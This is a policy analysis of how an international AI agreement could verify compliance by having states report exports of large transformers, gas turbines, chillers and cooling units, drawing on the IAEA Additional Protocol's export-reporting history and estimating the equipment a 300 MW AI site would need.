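# Sharing export data on AI facility equipment under an international agreement, on the model of the IAEA Additional Protocol

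## What an exchange of equipment export data would do

In an exchange of equipment export data, states would tell a common verification body what power and cooling equipment they ship abroad, so that the body could look for undeclared large data centres. The exchange would serve an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or conditions large-scale AI development. No such agreement is in force. The idea of sharing export data comes from nuclear control, where the Additional Protocol, a legal instrument modelled on a 1997 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) text, already obliges states to report exports of listed nuclear equipment.

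For example, a state with a transformer industry might report exporting two large transformers to a neighbouring country in March, each of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA; one MVA is close to one megawatt for most loads). The neighbour has also joined the agreement, and its facility declaration, which lists the location and power capacity of its AI facilities, contains a single site of 15 megawatts (MW). That site would not need 200 MVA, so the verification body, which holds both documents, would notice the discrepancy and ask what the transformers are for.

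Most answers will be routine. The neighbour may be building an aluminium smelter or replacing forty-year-old transformers in its grid, and if it names the substation, someone can go and check. If it cannot name a place, or names one where there is no transformer, the verification body has a lead it would not otherwise have had. The export report proves nothing by itself, since an agreement is unlikely to forbid owning a transformer, but it reduces the number of places inspectors have to consider.

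### What an AI agreement would limit, and what a state could hide

Most drafts limit training, the long computation that produces an AI model, and measure it by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from 10²² upwards. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found strict limits in four of them, ranging a thousandfold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement could also set conditions without capping the amount of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,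 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test a model for its usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely.

These rules all depend on knowing where the computers are. A state could comply at every site that inspectors visit and train the forbidden model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into checks on declared computing and a search for undeclared computing, and they point out that a violator will exploit whichever is weaker.

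Koopmanschap and Barten think that the search for hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail. They measure capacity in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and estimate that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. Above that size, satellite images are mostly enough to find a facility if nobody is trying to hide it. Below that size, facilities quickly become harder to detect. They conclude that if a state does try to hide its facilities, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. At full load, the two transformers in the example could power about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

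### What the transformer, the turbine and the chiller do

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Transmission lines supply large data centres at a voltage far too high for servers, so one or more large transformers at the site's substation lower it, and smaller ones nearer the server halls lower it again. The large transformers matter most for verification because all the power the site draws from the high-voltage grid passes through them. Baker and colleagues note that large AI data centres often have their own substations or a power plant next door.

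Operators install on-site gas turbines to generate electricity when the grid connection is late or too small, and some intend to run on them permanently. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as checking utility records for a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in those records, and the purchase of the turbines is then one of the few signs of it that verifiers could still find.

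Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools the water or other fluid that carries this heat out of the building. Some sites evaporate water instead, using roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt per hour, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues quote. Chillers use less water but more electricity. An AI facility may therefore need many chillers or only a few, depending on how it is cooled.

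The type of cooling equipment also varies with the size of the facility. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, vendors' standard designs use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are no different from ordinary commercial air conditioning.

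### What the existing proposals ask of states and suppliers

The main verification proposals focus on chips. Baker and colleagues would have companies declare which clusters of thousands of high-end chips they own and what they use them for. Companies would declare the uses through technology that keeps models and data confidential. To find undeclared clusters, the proposal relies on records of each chip's chain of custody, chips or servers that block forbidden work, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

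Baker and colleagues include supplier information in their scheme as one of fifteen supplementary mechanisms. Data-centre suppliers' public statements, and documents they disclose privately, could help to reveal hidden sites. The scheme classes a mechanism as supplementary when it covers too little or when a state could clearly get round it even if it were well run, which is a fair description of supplier records. But Baker and colleagues add that evading a weak check can trigger a stronger one. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few firms with the experience, and the firm's staff might reveal the project. A state that had its own factories build transformers in secret, to stay out of a foreign supplier's export report, would run the same risk.

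They also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity because high-end AI chips have few other uses. Both have a large physical footprint, but electricity has thousands of uses, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to look into a lot of unrelated business.

The MIRI draft is more detailed about declarations. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips), then update the register at least every 90 days. States would announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. If the chips cross a border, both the sending and receiving states would work with the agreement's technical body on routing, custody and receipt. An equipment exchange would need the same two-sided check. For chips sold before the agreement, Scher and colleagues would collect sales records from chip makers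 such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Their list includes no makers of transformers, turbines or chillers, though they mention technicians who install heating and cooling as people inspectors might interview.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are the most explicit in preferring to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. They argue that developers may soon spread one training run over many sites, that covert sites may be hard to find, that chips are closer to the activity an agreement regulates, and that few firms make them. They still advise monitoring both chips and data centres.

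*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a different division of work, in which the cooperative checks centre on chips because states can already observe the broad shape of each other's investment in computing and power infrastructure without permission. It also uses the planning assumption that spreading a training run over several data centres will reduce efficiency only slightly. If that proves right, a violator could avoid building the single very large site that power equipment is best at exposing.

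The four works that put chips first are weaker evidence of consensus than four independent works would be, because they share authors. Aaron Scher is an author of three and Miles Brundage of two.

None of these passages describes states reporting power or cooling equipment to each other. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption, but no category covers reports on power or cooling equipment. The categories are coarse and leave out even the supplier item in Baker and colleagues, so the missing category is only weak evidence that the proposals omit such reports. Two searches of research preprints found no proposal from 2025 or 2026 for international reporting of this equipment, but they did not cover government documents, think-tank reports or the press, where one may exist.

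### If chip tracking fails or starts late

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if chip tracking worked from the first day, the search for hidden sites would matter only when a state joined, because no new chips could reach such sites afterwards. Equipment reports would add little after that point. The case for them depends on chip tracking starting late or missing some chips, and there is good reason to expect both.

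Millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues think it has probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At one kilowatt per chip, the rate implied by 10 MW for 10,000 chips, a million chips need about 1,000 MW of power and the cooling to match. A 100 MVA transformer is much harder to smuggle than chips that fit in a suitcase, and its export may well have left a customs record years before any agreement began.

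This arithmetic somewhat overstates how well the method would work, because the missing chips may be spread across hundreds of ordinary server rooms that would never have received unusual equipment.

Equipment data would also be useful against a state that made its own chips, because the data do not depend on where the chips came from. A site needs its power supply before anyone can switch on a chip, so an export report could give warning before any chips were installed.

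A state might evade an exchange of export data by converting an aluminium smelter into a data centre. The smelter would need new cooling plant, but it already has transformers, so the state might not import any power equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check for such conversions.

The value of exchanging equipment export data depends on the compute limit that the agreement sets. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the exchange would be nearly useless. MIRI's table shows that 10,000 H100-equivalents reach that limit in a little over a day, and 1,000 reach it in under twelve days. A thousand such chips draw about 1 MW, which is too little to detect in the world's trade in electrical transformers. At the same rates, reaching a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years with 10,000 chips and about four months with 100,000. A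 violator who wanted to finish within months would therefore need roughly 100 MW, a load that equipment reports have some chance of exposing.

That advantage would shrink with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continues, and nothing else changes, work that now needs a 100 MW site would need only a 10 MW site in a little over two years. An exchange that took five years to negotiate could start after the period when it would have been most useful.

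### Four tests for a useful exchange

The first requirement is that the reports cover enough of the equipment a hidden AI facility would need. They include only equipment that crosses a border, so a state that makes its own transformers and turbines could equip a very large site without generating any export reports. A state that does not make them could still buy from a supplier outside the exchange.

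Next, whoever reads the reports has to tell AI use from other uses, which will be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, most of which would presumably have nothing to do with a violation. They also cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. Smelters, refineries and whole cities buy the same equipment. The nuclear list mostly avoids this problem because most of its entries cover only items made for nuclear use, but no electrical transformer is made specifically for AI. If 99 discrepancies in 100 turn out to come from factories, the verification body will stop investigating them.

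The verification body must also be able to resolve mismatches. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a demand that the state temporarily switch off its computing clusters. The agreement would have to grant the right to take each of these steps. When a state says that transformers went into the grid, this may be true in most cases, but a violator would say the same, so the verification body needs an inexpensive way to check. Otherwise unexplained transformers will accumulate, and the exchange will raise suspicions without settling them.

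Last, the major exporting and importing states all have to take part. If an importing state refuses, the verification body has records of exports to that state but no facility declarations to compare them with. The refusal of a large exporting state would be worse, because any buyer with something to hide could order equipment there without the export being reported.

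## How the Additional Protocol uses export reports

The duty to report exports of nuclear equipment was a response to the discovery of how Iraq had supplied a secret nuclear programme. After 1990, IAEA investigators found that the programme had relied on equipment and materials from other countries. According to *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, a 2023 paper by Goodman and Stern from the US State Department and Brookhaven National Laboratory, some of these imports were on the Trigger List, the supplier states' list of items that have only nuclear uses. Others were dual-use goods, which ordinary industry also buys. A state that sold Trigger List items had to obtain an assurance that the buyer would accept safeguards, but it had no duty to tell the IAEA about the sale.

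The supplier states dealt with dual-use goods through their own export controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates those controls, drew up a separate list and guidelines for such goods. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) recounts from the meeting records that the Agency, meanwhile, asked in early 1992 for reports on stocks of sensitive equipment, domestic production, exports and imports. Canada objected to reporting production, the United States to reporting production and stocks, and Japan to the whole proposal. By June the Agency had dropped its request for reports on production and stocks, along with its plan to verify the reports. A voluntary reporting scheme followed in 1993, and in 1997 the Additional Protocol made export reports compulsory for the states that adopt it.

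The Agency's first two drafts of the protocol included dual-use goods, but the list that states finally accepted, Annex II, is a copy of the mid-1990s Trigger List and omits them. If a state repeated Iraq's purchases today, the export reports would show only the equipment made for nuclear use. The protocol is therefore a limited precedent for an AI agreement, because transformers, turbines and chillers resemble the goods that the negotiators left out.

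### What an exporting state reports

For each export of an Annex II item, Article 2.a.(ix) requires a state to report the item's identity, the quantity, the location of intended use in the receiving state, and the date. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) set out the detail for each entry. Identity can include dimensions, capacity, serial numbers and the manufacturer's address. The date is a single day, and the location is the name and address of the organisation that will use the item, so a shipping agent's address would not be enough.

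The guidelines contain sample forms for an invented country, Ruritania. In one, dated 11 August, Ruritania reports three copper vapour lasers, with serial numbers, shipped on 15 May 2001 to a firm in neighbouring Exportania. States have 60 days after each quarter ends to report that quarter's exports, so the Agency may first hear of a shipment about five months after it left. A state that exported nothing must still send a form with the words "Nothing to declare", so that the Agency can tell a quarter without exports from a missing report.

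The phrase "especially designed or prepared" limits most Annex II entries to nuclear items. For example, the entry for reactor pressure vessels covers only metal vessels especially designed or prepared to contain a reactor core (Mayhew, 2022, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation). In 1997, Belgium proposed limiting all export reports to items of this kind. The United States objected that the test would depend on what the exporting country believed about the item, and it preferred technical parameters that anyone can measure. An AI agreement would have to rely on such parameters anyway.

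Governments often find it harder to discover what they should report than to fill in the form. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), who work at American national laboratories that help other countries prepare declarations, describe this problem in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*. A government may not know that a private company on its territory makes parts for nuclear plants. They advise officials to search company websites, trade publications and local news, then contact the firms and explain their duty to report. Transformer makers should be easier to find, but officials would still have to explain why an arms-control body wants their customers' addresses.

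The EU's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which thirteen member states concluded with the Agency, requires reports only for exports "out of the Community", so a shipment from Germany to Spain needs no report. If an AI agreement copied this clause, a facility in the EU could buy heavy electrical equipment from a factory in any other EU country without the verification body receiving an export report.

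### What the importing state reports, and who sees it

Only the exporting state routinely reports equipment shipments. The importing state confirms a shipment only if the Agency asks. For nuclear material such as uranium, roughly speaking, the shipper and receiver both report, and the Agency compares the two reports.

In its drafts, the Agency had gone further and asked for information on actual imports where states had it. In 1996 Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain proposed deleting this provision, while the United States, Britain, Nigeria and several others wanted to keep it. The United States then suggested that states provide the information on request. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany and eight other states supported a still narrower duty in January 1997, under which the importer would only confirm what the exporter had already reported. Austria, Australia and the Czech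 Republic wanted states to provide import information without being asked, but this was not adopted.

The compromise saved importers a good deal of paperwork, but it relies on exporters to report their shipments. The corrected wording in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) has the importer confirm information provided "by another State", so if the exporter reports nothing, the Agency has nothing for the importer to confirm. Routine import reports would give the Agency a way to catch an exporter that leaves shipments out, which is a reason for an AI agreement to require them despite the extra work.

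When the Agency asks an importing state to confirm a reported shipment, it sends the state the shipment's details. The state has 60 days to give the date of arrival or answer "not received". In the forms for the fictional state of Ruritania, the government confirms that 24 control rods from a foreign manufacturer have reached its power reactor. Under the IAEA guidelines, the answer must be specific enough to support a request for a visit, because Article 5.b gives inspectors access to locations that a state has identified in an import confirmation. An address in the exporter's report does not give them access under that article.

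States send export reports to the Agency, not to each other. An importing state sees the details of a shipment only when the Agency asks it to confirm them. In 1992 the European Community suggested also sending export licence information to the recipient, and Australia agreed, but the protocol contains no such arrangement.

Many states worried about commercial secrets even though only the Agency would read the reports. Japan pointed out that the Agency would hold far more confidential information than before and wanted detailed rules for handling it. Article 15 requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the Agency, approves and reviews this regime. Transformer makers would probably ask for similar protection, because a report listing the product, the customer's address and the delivery date would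 be useful to a competitor and perhaps to anyone planning to attack a power grid.

### How a question leads to a visit

Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a reason to visit a place that a state has named in an import confirmation. In Goodman and Stern's example, such a reason might arise when public trade data indicate that a state has exported nuclear equipment, but the export is missing from the state's reports. The IAEA official responsible for that country can then write to its government.

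The letter can take one of two legal forms. Under Article 2.c the Agency asks a state to amplify or clarify something it has declared. Article 4.d applies when the Agency has a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, or has found an inconsistency. The Agency must then give the state an opportunity to explain before it requests access, unless a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. A letter under Article 4.d can include a request for complementary access if the Agency thinks a visit is the right way to settle the matter.

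Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice that explains why they want access. At a location identified in an import confirmation, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. The state can ask for managed access, which restricts what inspectors see to protect secrets but must still let them answer the question that prompted the visit. If a state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means.

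The procedure is weaker when the importer answers "not received", because the state has then named no place to visit. Article 5.c partly helps by letting the Agency choose any location for environmental sampling, and inspectors may then look around there if the samples do not settle the question. Sampling works for nuclear plants because handling uranium or plutonium tends to leave traces. A data centre leaves no such residue, so an AI agreement that copied Article 5.c would need a different test for inspectors to carry out on arrival.

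### How Annex I covers equipment made at home

Annex I of the protocol covers equipment that a state makes at home, which generates no export report. It lists 15 activities, mostly the manufacture of items that are also on Annex II, such as rotor tubes for gas centrifuges. Each year, states describe the scale of operations at every location where these activities take place. For example, Ruritania declares a workshop that can make about 200 rotor tubes and centrifuges a year and made 20 in the reporting period.

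The phrase "scale of operations" is a compromise. The Agency had asked for annual production and production capacity. Brazil wanted the right to withhold such figures, and Belgium expected firms to be reluctant to release actual production figures. The United States replied that a large difference between capacity and production might point to undeclared activity. Germany thought rough orders of magnitude would be enough to notice such a difference, and the final text comes close to the German view. States do not have to declare a factory that could make a listed item but does not.

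An AI agreement that covered only exports would have no equivalent of Annex I, a gap that would matter most in the states with the largest electrical industries. Annual declarations of how many large transformers each factory makes would fill much of that gap. Governments might not accept them, though, since some fought hard over declaring the output of a few specialised nuclear workshops.

The negotiators fought hardest over materials with other uses. The Agency wanted manufacturers of beryllium, boron-10 and tritium on the list. Mayhew reports that Richard Hooper, then an IAEA director, distinguished between signs that are necessary and sufficient for the presence of a process that produces nuclear material and signs that merely suggest it. Beryllium only suggests such a process, because other materials can do the same job. Hooper considered tritium different because its existence showed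 that there was nuclear material somewhere. The negotiators still left out all three. By Hooper's test, a transformer would also merely suggest the presence of an AI facility.

Nuclear-grade graphite is a more encouraging precedent. Annex I defines it by purity and density, without reference to its use, and much of it goes to customers outside the nuclear industry. In the Ruritanian forms, one company makes about 600 tonnes a year and declares its production even though all but about 10 tonnes go to non-nuclear uses. Annex II, by contrast, covers only graphite for use in a nuclear reactor, so exports for other purposes need no report.

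Australia wanted to place on record that the Annex I entry covered production for every purpose, and the United States and Britain agreed. Germany answered that not being very explicit sometimes helped in reaching consensus. An AI agreement could model an entry for transformers above a given MVA rating on the graphite entry. The wording would have to be more explicit than Germany wished, or exporters could claim that their transformers were for something other than AI facilities.

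### How analysts compare the declarations

IAEA analysts compare what a state says about its nuclear programme with its other declarations, inspection results and outside information, a method they call consistency analysis. Sevini, Idinger and colleagues (2014) explain how export reports are used in this method in *States' Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP) and the Significance for Safeguards*, a paper they presented at an IAEA symposium on behalf of the Agency, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

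Analysts first check whether the exporting state has declared that it manufactures the items it exports. They then check whether the amount it makes matches what its own nuclear industry needs plus what it sells abroad. For the recipient, they check whether the imports fit the plants it has declared. They also start from the declared plants and look for the source of the equipment, since the state must have either imported it or made it at home.

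Sevini and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious example. State A is expanding a declared enrichment plant, which uses gas centrifuges to raise the proportion of the fissile isotope in uranium. Last year State A made about 10,000 rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside the centrifuges, assembled about 3,000 centrifuges, and exported 1,000 tubes to State B. Sevini and colleagues ask whether these data are consistent but leave the question open.

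If each centrifuge contains one tube, State A used 3,000 tubes and exported 1,000, which leaves 6,000 unexplained, enough for another plant twice the size of last year's expansion. But some centrifuge designs join several tubes end to end. With three tubes in each machine, the 3,000 centrifuges would use 9,000, and the 1,000 exports would account for the rest. Some tubes could also be in storage or have been scrapped. An analyst would have to know the design, or ask, before drawing conclusions from the 6,000 figure.

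For State B, analysts would check whether it assembles centrifuges and, if it has a protocol, whether it has declared this under Annex I. They would also check whether it has a declared enrichment plant that needs about 1,000 tubes, what else it has imported, and whether it has resold the tubes. If B has no enrichment plant and no customer for the tubes, the Agency has good reason to write to it.

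The Ruritanian forms contain a similar puzzle, presumably by accident. Ruritania reports exporting 34 and then 21 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite, both from a company called United Carbon, but its sample Annex I declaration for the same year names only Specialty Metals Co. as a maker of such graphite. United Carbon might have sold old stock, or the drafters might not have compared the two forms. If a real government submitted these forms, an analyst would have to ask it to explain the mismatch.

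Besides export reports, analysts use customs statistics, records of individual shipments and reports of attempts to buy nuclear equipment. These other sources help to show when an export report is missing, which export reports alone cannot do.

Comparing exports with declared facilities is easier for centrifuges than it would be for data centres. Rotor tubes are made for centrifuges, so an analyst who knows the design can work out how many tubes the declared plants need. The 6,000 missing tubes would be alarming because they have few innocent uses, whereas 6,000 MVA of transformers would have many.

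### What the reports have achieved

Goodman and Stern write that comparing reported exports and imports has helped in "detecting anomalies and driving investigations". The reports have been especially useful where the Agency knows little. If a state with an Additional Protocol reports an export to a state without one, the Agency learns something about the recipient it would not otherwise know. The same is true of exports to states that have reduced reporting duties under a small quantities protocol because they have so little nuclear material.

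Export reports and other trade data also help analysts to date events. The Agency has sometimes used them to determine when an activity started or stopped, and in some cases the resulting timeline contradicted what it had heard from other sources. A verification body for AI could use trade data in the same way. If a state said that it had begun building a data centre after an agreement came into force, but its electrical transformers had arrived two years earlier, the body could ask about the discrepancy.

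This is encouraging, but it is a general account from people who work within the system. Goodman and Stern name no country and do not say how many exports states report each year, how many discrepancies turn up, or how many of these lead to a visit. The Agency's annual reports do not show what the export reports contributed either, because according to Rosenthal and colleagues they give general results but none for individual states. For 2007, for example, the Agency reported that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities in 47 of the 82 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, and that it was still evaluating the other 35.

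There is therefore no public detection rate or false-alarm rate that an AI agreement could adopt. For a scheme that covers transformers, the lack of a false-alarm rate is the more serious problem. A verification body could publish yearly totals of reports, questions and resolved cases without naming any state or company, which would give designers of later schemes some data to use.

Export reports also give the Agency only limited insight into states without a protocol. The Agency can read about an export to such a state, and its analysts might use the report to decide where to point a satellite. But it cannot use Article 2.a.(ix) to demand a confirmation or Article 5 to visit the address.

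### Why Annex II is still a list from the 1990s

The negotiators accepted Annex II almost without discussion because experts had already spent years on the Trigger List and nobody wanted to start again. They expected to update the annex from time to time, but it has not changed since 1997. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept revising the Trigger List, which reached its fourteenth revision in 2019.

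The two lists now differ a good deal. Sevini and colleagues count 50 changes to the Trigger List from a single review between 2010 and 2013. The suppliers have added heat exchangers and neutron detectors for reactors, as well as plutonium conversion plants. They have also lowered the threshold for nuclear-grade graphite from 30 tonnes in twelve months to one kilogram. The protocol still uses the 30-tonne threshold, so a state can export 20 tonnes of reactor graphite in a year without having to report it.

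Annex II does not follow the Trigger List automatically, because many developing states were outside the suppliers' group and did not want it to write rules for them. When the Board adopted the list for voluntary reports in 1993, these states insisted that this implied no approval of the group and that later changes would need the Board's consent. The protocol kept this separation between the group's decisions and the Board's.

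On paper, updating the annexes is still fairly simple. Under Article 16.b the Board can amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later. National parliaments do not have to ratify it. During the negotiations, Egypt, Germany and others wanted each state to approve amendments for itself, while Spain and Brazil wanted a vote by the General Conference, in which all member states sit. Belgium proposed the working group as a compromise. Any member state may take part, and the group would normally decide by consensus, so a few objectors could hold up a change that most states want.

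In practice, nobody has made a formal proposal. A committee on strengthening safeguards discussed the annexes in September 2006 and met with what Sevini and colleagues call a "wide range of objections". Its two-year mandate ended without agreement on any recommendation on any subject, and Mayhew notes that many regarded its work as political rather than technical. Goodman and Stern observe that a procedure meant to be simple now looks like a significant hurdle because so many years have passed. A working group would have to deal with decades of changes at once, whereas the negotiators had imagined a few at a time.

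Goodman and Stern suggest that the Agency explain what difference an update would make, and that supplier states assess which exports the old list misses. Both steps are sensible, but they would not remove the need for consensus.

The annexes are probably still unchanged as of October 2026. Mayhew (2023) and Goodman and Stern both found that no one had yet used the amendment procedure. A September 2024 copy of the IAEA's web page for the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* lists only the 1998 corrections, and a search for a later amendment found none.

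An equipment list for an AI agreement would probably go out of date faster than Annex II has. Operators could switch to cooling equipment not on the list or buy several smaller transformers instead of a large one. The agreement should therefore schedule reviews in advance, perhaps every two years, so that no government has to request one. It could also let the verification body's technical staff adjust size thresholds within agreed limits and require a vote of the parties only to add new types of equipment.

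## Choosing which transformers, turbines and cooling units to report

Richard Hooper's test for Annex I, which separates necessary and sufficient signs of a nuclear process from merely indicative ones, can also help sort the equipment an AI facility needs. The March 1997 meeting record that Mayhew quotes shows that Hooper applied the test strictly. Boron-10 goes into reactor control rods and is even more important for preventing accidental chain reactions, but Hooper pointed out that it has other uses and does not necessarily imply anything non-peaceful.

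Large transformers meet one of the two conditions in this test. They are close to necessary, because a site that takes hundreds of megawatts from the high-voltage grid cannot run without one, but far from sufficient, because every city and steelworks needs them too. Gas turbines meet neither condition, since most data centres run on grid power and most turbines go to power stations. Chillers also meet neither, since some data centres avoid them and most large hospitals have them.

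Nuclear law permits listing such items. Mayhew notes that no rule limits Annex II to goods with only one use, and that its drafters left this open deliberately in case the Board wanted to add others. He also stresses that the annexes exist to inform the Agency, not to control trade. An AI agreement could likewise state that transformer makers may still legally sell listed products to anyone.

A liquid-cooling distribution unit (CDU) comes closer to passing Hooper's test. It is a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that circulates coolant through server racks and transfers their heat to the building's water system. Operators need it because they now pack AI chips very tightly. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power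 at its peak as 65 households. Such a rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, more than fans can practically remove from one cabinet.

CDUs still fall short of Hooper's standard. Servers with H100s can run on air cooling, so a violator could avoid CDUs by using older chips or packing servers less densely. Weather services and physics laboratories also buy CDUs for supercomputers. But the owner of a large supercomputer is usually known, and a state that imported 150 CDUs could offer few explanations other than an AI facility.

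*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends finding undeclared data centres by monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and operate them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments use customs data to track key components of large AI computing sites. To turn either suggestion into a reporting duty, negotiators would need a list of equipment that specifies sizes, and those sizes depend on what a single site buys.

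### What a 300 MW site would buy

A site that draws 300 MW at full load might use 240 MW for its servers, with the other 60 MW going to cooling and electrical losses. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. That figure comes from Nvidia's server datasheet and excludes the building's cooling, so the 240 MW could power about 185,000 H100s. At the rates in the MIRI draft, those chips would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over two months.

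If the site runs on grid power, its main transformers must carry about 316 MVA. This is more than the site's 300 MW load because some of the current does no useful work (the calculation uses a power factor of 0.95). An operator who wants to keep running when one transformer fails might buy four 110 MVA units, since any three can carry the load. Hilco Global (2026), an advisory firm, writes that each modern AI data centre needs multiple utility-scale transformers, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm the number. About 130 smaller transformers of 2.5 MVA would lower the voltage again nearer the servers.

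A site that generates its own power needs more capacity than it uses, because turbines break down and the load varies. The IEA estimates that operators must overbuild by 30 to 70 per cent relative to demand, so a 300 MW site would need 390 to 510 MW of capacity. Bigica (2026) reports in *The Gigawatt Era* that the turbine maker Baker Hughes sees a "sweet spot" in off-grid power for sites of 150 to 300 MW. One turbine it offers them is the NovaLT16, which produces roughly 16 MW. The 300 MW site would need 25 to 32 of these, or 8 to 11 machines of 50 MW. The biggest power-station units exceed 600 MW, so one could supply two such sites, but both would lose power whenever it stopped.

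Generators of 16 or 50 MW produce electricity at a voltage that the smaller transformers at the server halls can take directly. The operator of a site with its own turbines might therefore buy no large transformers, unless it also wanted a full grid connection.

The number of cooling units is harder to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers as long boxes rated at a few hundred tons of refrigeration each. At 400 tons, or 1.4 MW of heat, per chiller, the site needs 171 chillers to remove 240 MW, or about 205 with a fifth more as spares. With large water-cooled chillers of 7 MW each, it would need about 42, including spares. If liquid carries four-fifths of the heat away from the chips and each coolant distribution unit (CDU) handles 1.5 MW, the site needs about 154 CDUs, again including a fifth more as spares.

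| Equipment | Supplied from the grid | Supplied by on-site turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | 4 of 110 MVA (440 MVA in all) | None, or the same 4 with a full grid connection |
| Gas turbines | None | 25–32 of 16 MW, or 8–11 of 50 MW |
| Chillers | About 42 water-cooled or 205 air-cooled | The same |
| CDUs, if liquid-cooled | About 154 | The same |

We searched for a real site with published equipment orders to check these numbers against, but found none. The transformer count is probably right to within two or three units for transformers of this size, because it follows from the load and one common rule about spares. The chiller count could be badly wrong, because a site that cools its chips with warm water can release most of the heat to the outdoor air and may need hardly any chillers.

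The two versions of the site may share no large power equipment, so a list of transformers alone could miss the turbine site completely. Both versions have the same cooling plant, which is the main argument for listing some cooling equipment even though chillers are ordinary goods.

### How much of each market goes to data centres

The best figure for gas turbines comes from a managing director of Siemens Energy, who told Bigica that data-centre projects make up about 25 per cent of the company's gas turbine order book. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the company's backlog as 69 gigawatts (GW), against 116 GW for GE Vernova and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. Data centres' share of the three companies' combined backlog would be about 8 per cent if the other two had no data-centre orders, and about 25 per cent if they had the same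 proportion as Siemens Energy.

However, some of the turbines in that 25 per cent may go to power stations that serve data centres through the grid. An export report for such a turbine would name the power station as the place of use. The share going to data centres themselves is probably much lower. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. According to S&P Global, Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, or about 575 GW over five years. On-site plants would then take roughly 3 to 8 per cent, with the largest overbuild included in the upper figure.

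A rougher estimate gives a similar share. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), puts the American pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centres at 47 GW. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests that about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building, which would amount to 9 GW if they are of average size. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* puts world orders for gas power plants in 2025 at 130 GW, so the share would be about 7 per cent.

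The evidence on what share of transformers goes to data centres is poor. The investor newsletter Briefs reports that Prolec GE, GE Vernova's transformer business, told investors that data centres made up 10 per cent of its sales in 2024 and would reach 20 per cent in 2025. This is a second-hand account of one company, and sales in dollars may include many small transformers that no agreement would list. The world share could well be lower, since the United States is the largest data-centre market. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, though a fast-growing industry buys a larger share of new equipment than its share of electricity use. A working figure of 10 per cent seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 5 to 20 per cent.

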